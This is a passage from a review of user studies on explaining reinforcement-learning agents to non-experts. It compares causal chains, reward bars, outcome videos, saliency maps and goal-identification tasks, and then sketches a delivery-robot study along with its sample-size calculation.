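Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people recruited online, in four groups of 30. Everyone watched five short clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. One group got no explanations. The other three could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action, and each got a different kind of answer: a causal chain, a more detailed causal chain, or a statement that the action was likely to increase a relevant variable. The last kind used a template from Khan and colleagues.

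Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They scored 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so the maximum was 16.

| Explanation | Mean score | Gain over no explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 2.40 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 1.67 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.43 | 0.930 |
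| None | 8.53 | | |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The simpler causal explanations also beat the relevant-variable ones by 1.97 points (p = 0.034).

Answering "I don't know" every time would earn 8 points, and the group without explanations scored barely higher. When the researchers gave no credit for "I don't know", the averages hardly changed, so people had mostly chosen an answer. They got about 5.5 of the eight questions right with causal explanations and 4.2 without. The gain is real, but its size is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 2.40-point gain runs from 0.53 to 4.27.

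People rated the causal explanations as more complete and more satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but they did not report significantly better understanding. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take longer to develop, or that the agent wasn't a trustworthy player. Leaving trust in an untrustworthy agent unchanged would do no harm.

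The causal chains helped people predict the agent, which partly addresses the worry that such chains describe the game and not the agent. But this agent was unusually easy to predict from its causal model, and the chains might not help with an agent whose actions are harder to predict that way.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tested prediction, with 81 people and a much simpler task. An agent had to go up or down to reach a green square, and one kind of coloured object was dangerous. The researchers chose the dangerous object after each person's first guess, so that the guess was always wrong. Participants then saw the agent's path, with or without an explanation, and predicted its path in two more rounds.

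| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential: names the danger or goal that influences each path | 85.7% |
| Average action values of the two paths | 66.7% |
| Heat map of values across the grid | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference between the experiential explanations and no explanation was significant. With about 20 people in each group, the gap between 85.7% and 66.7% is a difference of four people. A study would need about 75 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

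The task also suited the experiential explanations. One of them warned that the path down passed "dangerous blue obstacles", which people had to know in the later rounds. The task then tested whether people could apply that fact, and most could. Someone who read that the average values were 9.84 and 9.66 had to work it out alone. This fits the assumption of Cruz and colleagues that action values mean little to non-experts, though it doesn't show that a chance of success would mean more to them.

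People found the experiential explanations easier to understand than the heat maps or action values, and more satisfying than the heat maps. The experiential explanations had the highest average on every rating except trust. The researchers report no results from people for their harder task, the survival game.

### Working out what the agent cares about

A customer may care less about where a delivery robot turns next than about whether it prioritizes protecting the parcel or staying on schedule. Two research groups tested this using agents with different priorities.

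Septon and colleagues showed people agents driving on a highway or playing Ms Pac-Man. After exclusions, the highway study had 127 participants and the Ms Pac-Man study had 159. Some participants saw bar charts of the expected rewards of each type, and others saw only short videos. The researchers showed either moments when the agent's decision mattered most or moments sampled from everything it did. Participants then said which of two reward types the agent preferred, or that it had no preference, for several pairs.

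The bars significantly improved the answers in both studies. Choosing important moments helped only in Ms Pac-Man, and only without bars, though it did seem to help with the subtlest cases. For a highway agent that valued speed only slightly more than changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with bars and important moments, 44% with bars and sampled moments, and 18% with sampled videos alone.

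Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. Participants were asked about the relative importance of named rewards, and the bars showed a number for each one. People without the bars had to infer the agent's priorities from its driving. This is a fair test of whether people can read the chart, but it doesn't show that they could predict the agent's behaviour or its results.

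Amitai and colleagues used a similar highway task to test their videos, which show what the agent did and what it would have done after its second-best action. In their first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation for three agents. In the second, 49 people each saw every kind except the plain summary.

| What people saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study |
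|---|---|---|---|
| Summary videos only | 31% | not tested | 5.4 |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% | 4.9 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| Outcome videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone in both studies. The researchers conclude that the videos show what happens and the bars show why it matters to the agent. However, the combination included bars for both actions, while people who saw only bars got them for the chosen action alone. At the fork, those people would see −3 for crashes on the long route but not the −6 for the other route. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the second set of bars, not the videos.

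The figures of 42% and 45% are also hard to interpret. Amitai and colleagues call both better than random. That would be true if people could also answer "no preference", as in the studies by Septon and colleagues, but with only two options, random guessing would average 50%.

Choosing a type of explanation by its satisfaction ratings would have led to the wrong choice. The ratings were highest for the summary videos, which had the worst accuracy, though the differences weren't significant. In the second study, 26 of the 49 people ranked the combination last, even though it had helped them most. One person wrote that it was "too confusing for me".

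### When more information gets in the way

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) gave 124 university students reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. None of the students majored in computer science or had taken a course on AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. Each time, the students predicted its choice, then saw what it did along with any explanation. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made decisions, which the researchers scored.

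Students who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Taken separately, the reward bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012) and the saliency maps a weaker one (p = 0.086). However, the tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and students got credit for writing that the agent tried to maximise its score. Some may just have repeated the tutorial.

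The bars also helped a few students find a fault in the agent. It expected penalties for damaging its own side even when it attacked an enemy, because its training had included random moves that sometimes hit friendly units. The eight students who noticed this had all seen the bars, but they made up only about one in eight of those who had.

When students predicted the agent's actions, however, no explanation was best throughout, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. At three decision points, the students with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. At one of these, students without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen. Students with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At a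 different decision point, everyone who had only the reward bars was wrong, because the agent's own health mattered and the bars didn't show it.

The study of contrastive explanations found a similar drawback. Participants used a decision tree to predict an agent's moves through a maze. A complete tree gave the agent's action in every case. A contrastive tree gave the action only where the agent differed from "Alice", a player whose simple rule the participants had memorised, and otherwise read "same as Alice". The smaller trees had four or five endpoints, and the larger ones had nine or ten.

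Of 87 people, 36 failed the practice questions, which left 51. They answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when only the contrastive tree was large. When the contrastive tree was the smaller one, speed did not differ significantly. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, with no significant differences. The extra time people took with the contrastive tree seems to have gone into applying Alice's rule. Forgetting the rule can't explain much of it, because 98% of people recalled the rule correctly halfway through.

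Comparing the robot's two routes could still help, because those trees described a whole policy and listed actions without their consequences. Someone who asks why the robot didn't take the short route already has that route in mind, so naming it doesn't give them more to keep track of.

### Recognising the goal

The most recent of these studies compared four explanations on the same agents. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms Pac-Man agents with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 people saw 16 game situations with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the list. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

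| Explanation | Correct | Self-rated understanding out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The two explanations that covered the future did best, but the reward forecasts ranked that high mostly because of one goal. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs, and 50.5% did. For the other goals, people who saw the forecasts did little better than guessing. The forecasts didn't name the source of each reward, which people needed to tell dots from ghosts.

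The video's success is also less surprising than it seems, because a viewer who watches the agent chase ghosts can infer that it is trying to catch them. Even so, people often mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost-hunting one, since both eat dots, and an outcome that several goals share is little help in telling which one the agent is pursuing.

People judged their own understanding badly. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although they answered correctly about half as often with it. They gave the reward forecasts the lowest score on every rating, although their answers with them were the second most accurate. With the descriptions of the next action, people were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but their very confident answers were right only 21% of the time. The video was the only explanation for which accuracy mostly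 rose with confidence.

Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, each person answered only four questions per explanation, and the study didn't check whether people were still paying attention. The agents also made occasional poor moves, which could have made their goals harder to identify.

### Where the results agree and where they clash

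| Study | Task | Most helpful explanation | Did the ratings agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | Predict the next action | Causal chain | Partly: satisfaction rose, trust didn't |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Predict the route | Named dangers and goals | Mostly, but not on trust |
| Septon and colleagues | Compare priorities | Reward bars | No |
| Amitai and colleagues | Compare priorities | Outcome videos with reward bars | No |
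| Anderson and colleagues | Describe the agent | Reward bars with saliency maps | Not reported |
| Towers and colleagues | Identify the goal | Video of similar play | Only for the video |

Explanations that mention consequences or rewards helped people in all six studies. None of the studies that measured trust found a significant gain. Satisfaction didn't consistently track performance, so it can't replace a measure of performance. The pilot survey by van der Waa and colleagues asked people only for their preferences, and therefore doesn't show whether those explanations would have helped.

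Results differ on whether combining explanations helps. Amitai and colleagues found a large benefit, and Septon and colleagues found almost none. Anderson and colleagues found that it helped people describe the agent but made some of their predictions worse. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers combined. Amitai and colleagues added new information to the bars, while Septon and colleagues mostly changed which moments people saw. The students in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game also got new information, but they had to use it under time pressure.

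Forecasts of reward worked well in Septon and colleagues' study but poorly in Towers and colleagues' study, even though both used Ms Pac-Man. The task explains much of the difference. Septon and colleagues labelled their bars with the same rewards they asked participants about. In Towers and colleagues' study of goals, people saw unlabelled amounts and had to work out which goal would produce them.

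The differences can't be due to who took part, because almost all the participants were members of the public or students without training in AI. Towers and colleagues present their task as a stand-in for debugging, but none of these studies specifically recruited the engineers who would do it. An engineer might make good use of a reward forecast that confused these participants.

All the tasks also test what people understand about the agent's actions or goals, not what they expect to happen as a result. A customer could predict every turn the delivery robot makes, correctly say that it gives avoiding crashes higher priority than avoiding delays, and still wrongly believe that it never crashes.

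### A study of the delivery robot

A researcher could fill that gap with an online study of people who receive parcels. Participants would watch the robot choose a route at six forks, including the familiar one, and read a caption after each choice. The researcher would randomly assign them to groups, and the captions would depend on the group.

| Group | Caption at the familiar fork |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The robot took the long route. |
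| Vague | The robot took the long route because it offers the best balance of safety and speed. |
| Chance of success | The robot took the long route. It arrives nine times in ten that way and eight times in ten by the short route. |
| Full comparison | The same as for chance of success, plus: The extra safety is worth 4 points and the extra time costs 2. |

Gyevnar and Towers recommend a group that gets no explanations, to measure how much people can guess. The vague caption is a placebo. If it raises satisfaction as much as the full comparison does, the increase comes from having an explanation, not from its content.

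In the main test, people would predict the robot's choice at 12 new forks, using a map that shows each route's length and arrival rate. The safer route should be worth the extra steps at only half of the forks. At one of the others, for example, it might raise the chance of arriving by 0.1, which gains 4 points on average, but take six more steps, which loses 6. Someone who assumes that robots always choose the safer route would then get only six right, the number expected from guessing.

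Three further questions would cover what the earlier studies left out:

- Out of 100 trips from the familiar fork, how many would crash by each route? The answers are 10 and 20.
- The robot arrived by the long route today. Would it probably have arrived by the short one? It would.
- Here is a second robot, which takes the short route at the same fork. Does it have the same priorities? It doesn't, because someone has set its penalty for each step to 3 by mistake.

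People would also rate their trust in each robot after reading that the second robot's settings are supposed to match the first's. A useful explanation should widen the gap between the two ratings, regardless of how it affects their average.

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth finding. For two groups, the usual formula is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of people per group, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and Δ is the difference in average score. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of Δ.

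Showing that one explanation is better than another takes far more participants than showing that an explanation is better than none. The intervals that Madumal and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 2.8 points out of 16. With that much variation, a study needs only 22 people per group to detect the 2.4-point difference they found between causal explanations and no explanation, but 229 per group to detect the 0.73-point difference between their two causal explanations.

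On a 12-question test, the same spread would be about 2.1 questions. If the smallest gain that matters is one extra correct answer, the formula gives 70 people per group. But the researcher would want to compare each of the two explanations (the full comparison and the chance of success) with no explanation, and also with each other. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across these three comparisons, each needs a stricter limit, which replaces 1.96 with 2.39 in the formula and raises the number to 93 per group.

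Some people will also fail the attention checks. Amitai and colleagues excluded 32 of the 147 people in their first study, so recruiting 120 per group, or 480 in all, should leave enough. A small pilot would test whether the assumed standard deviation (σ = 2.1) is realistic. If σ were 2.5, each group would need 131 people after exclusions.
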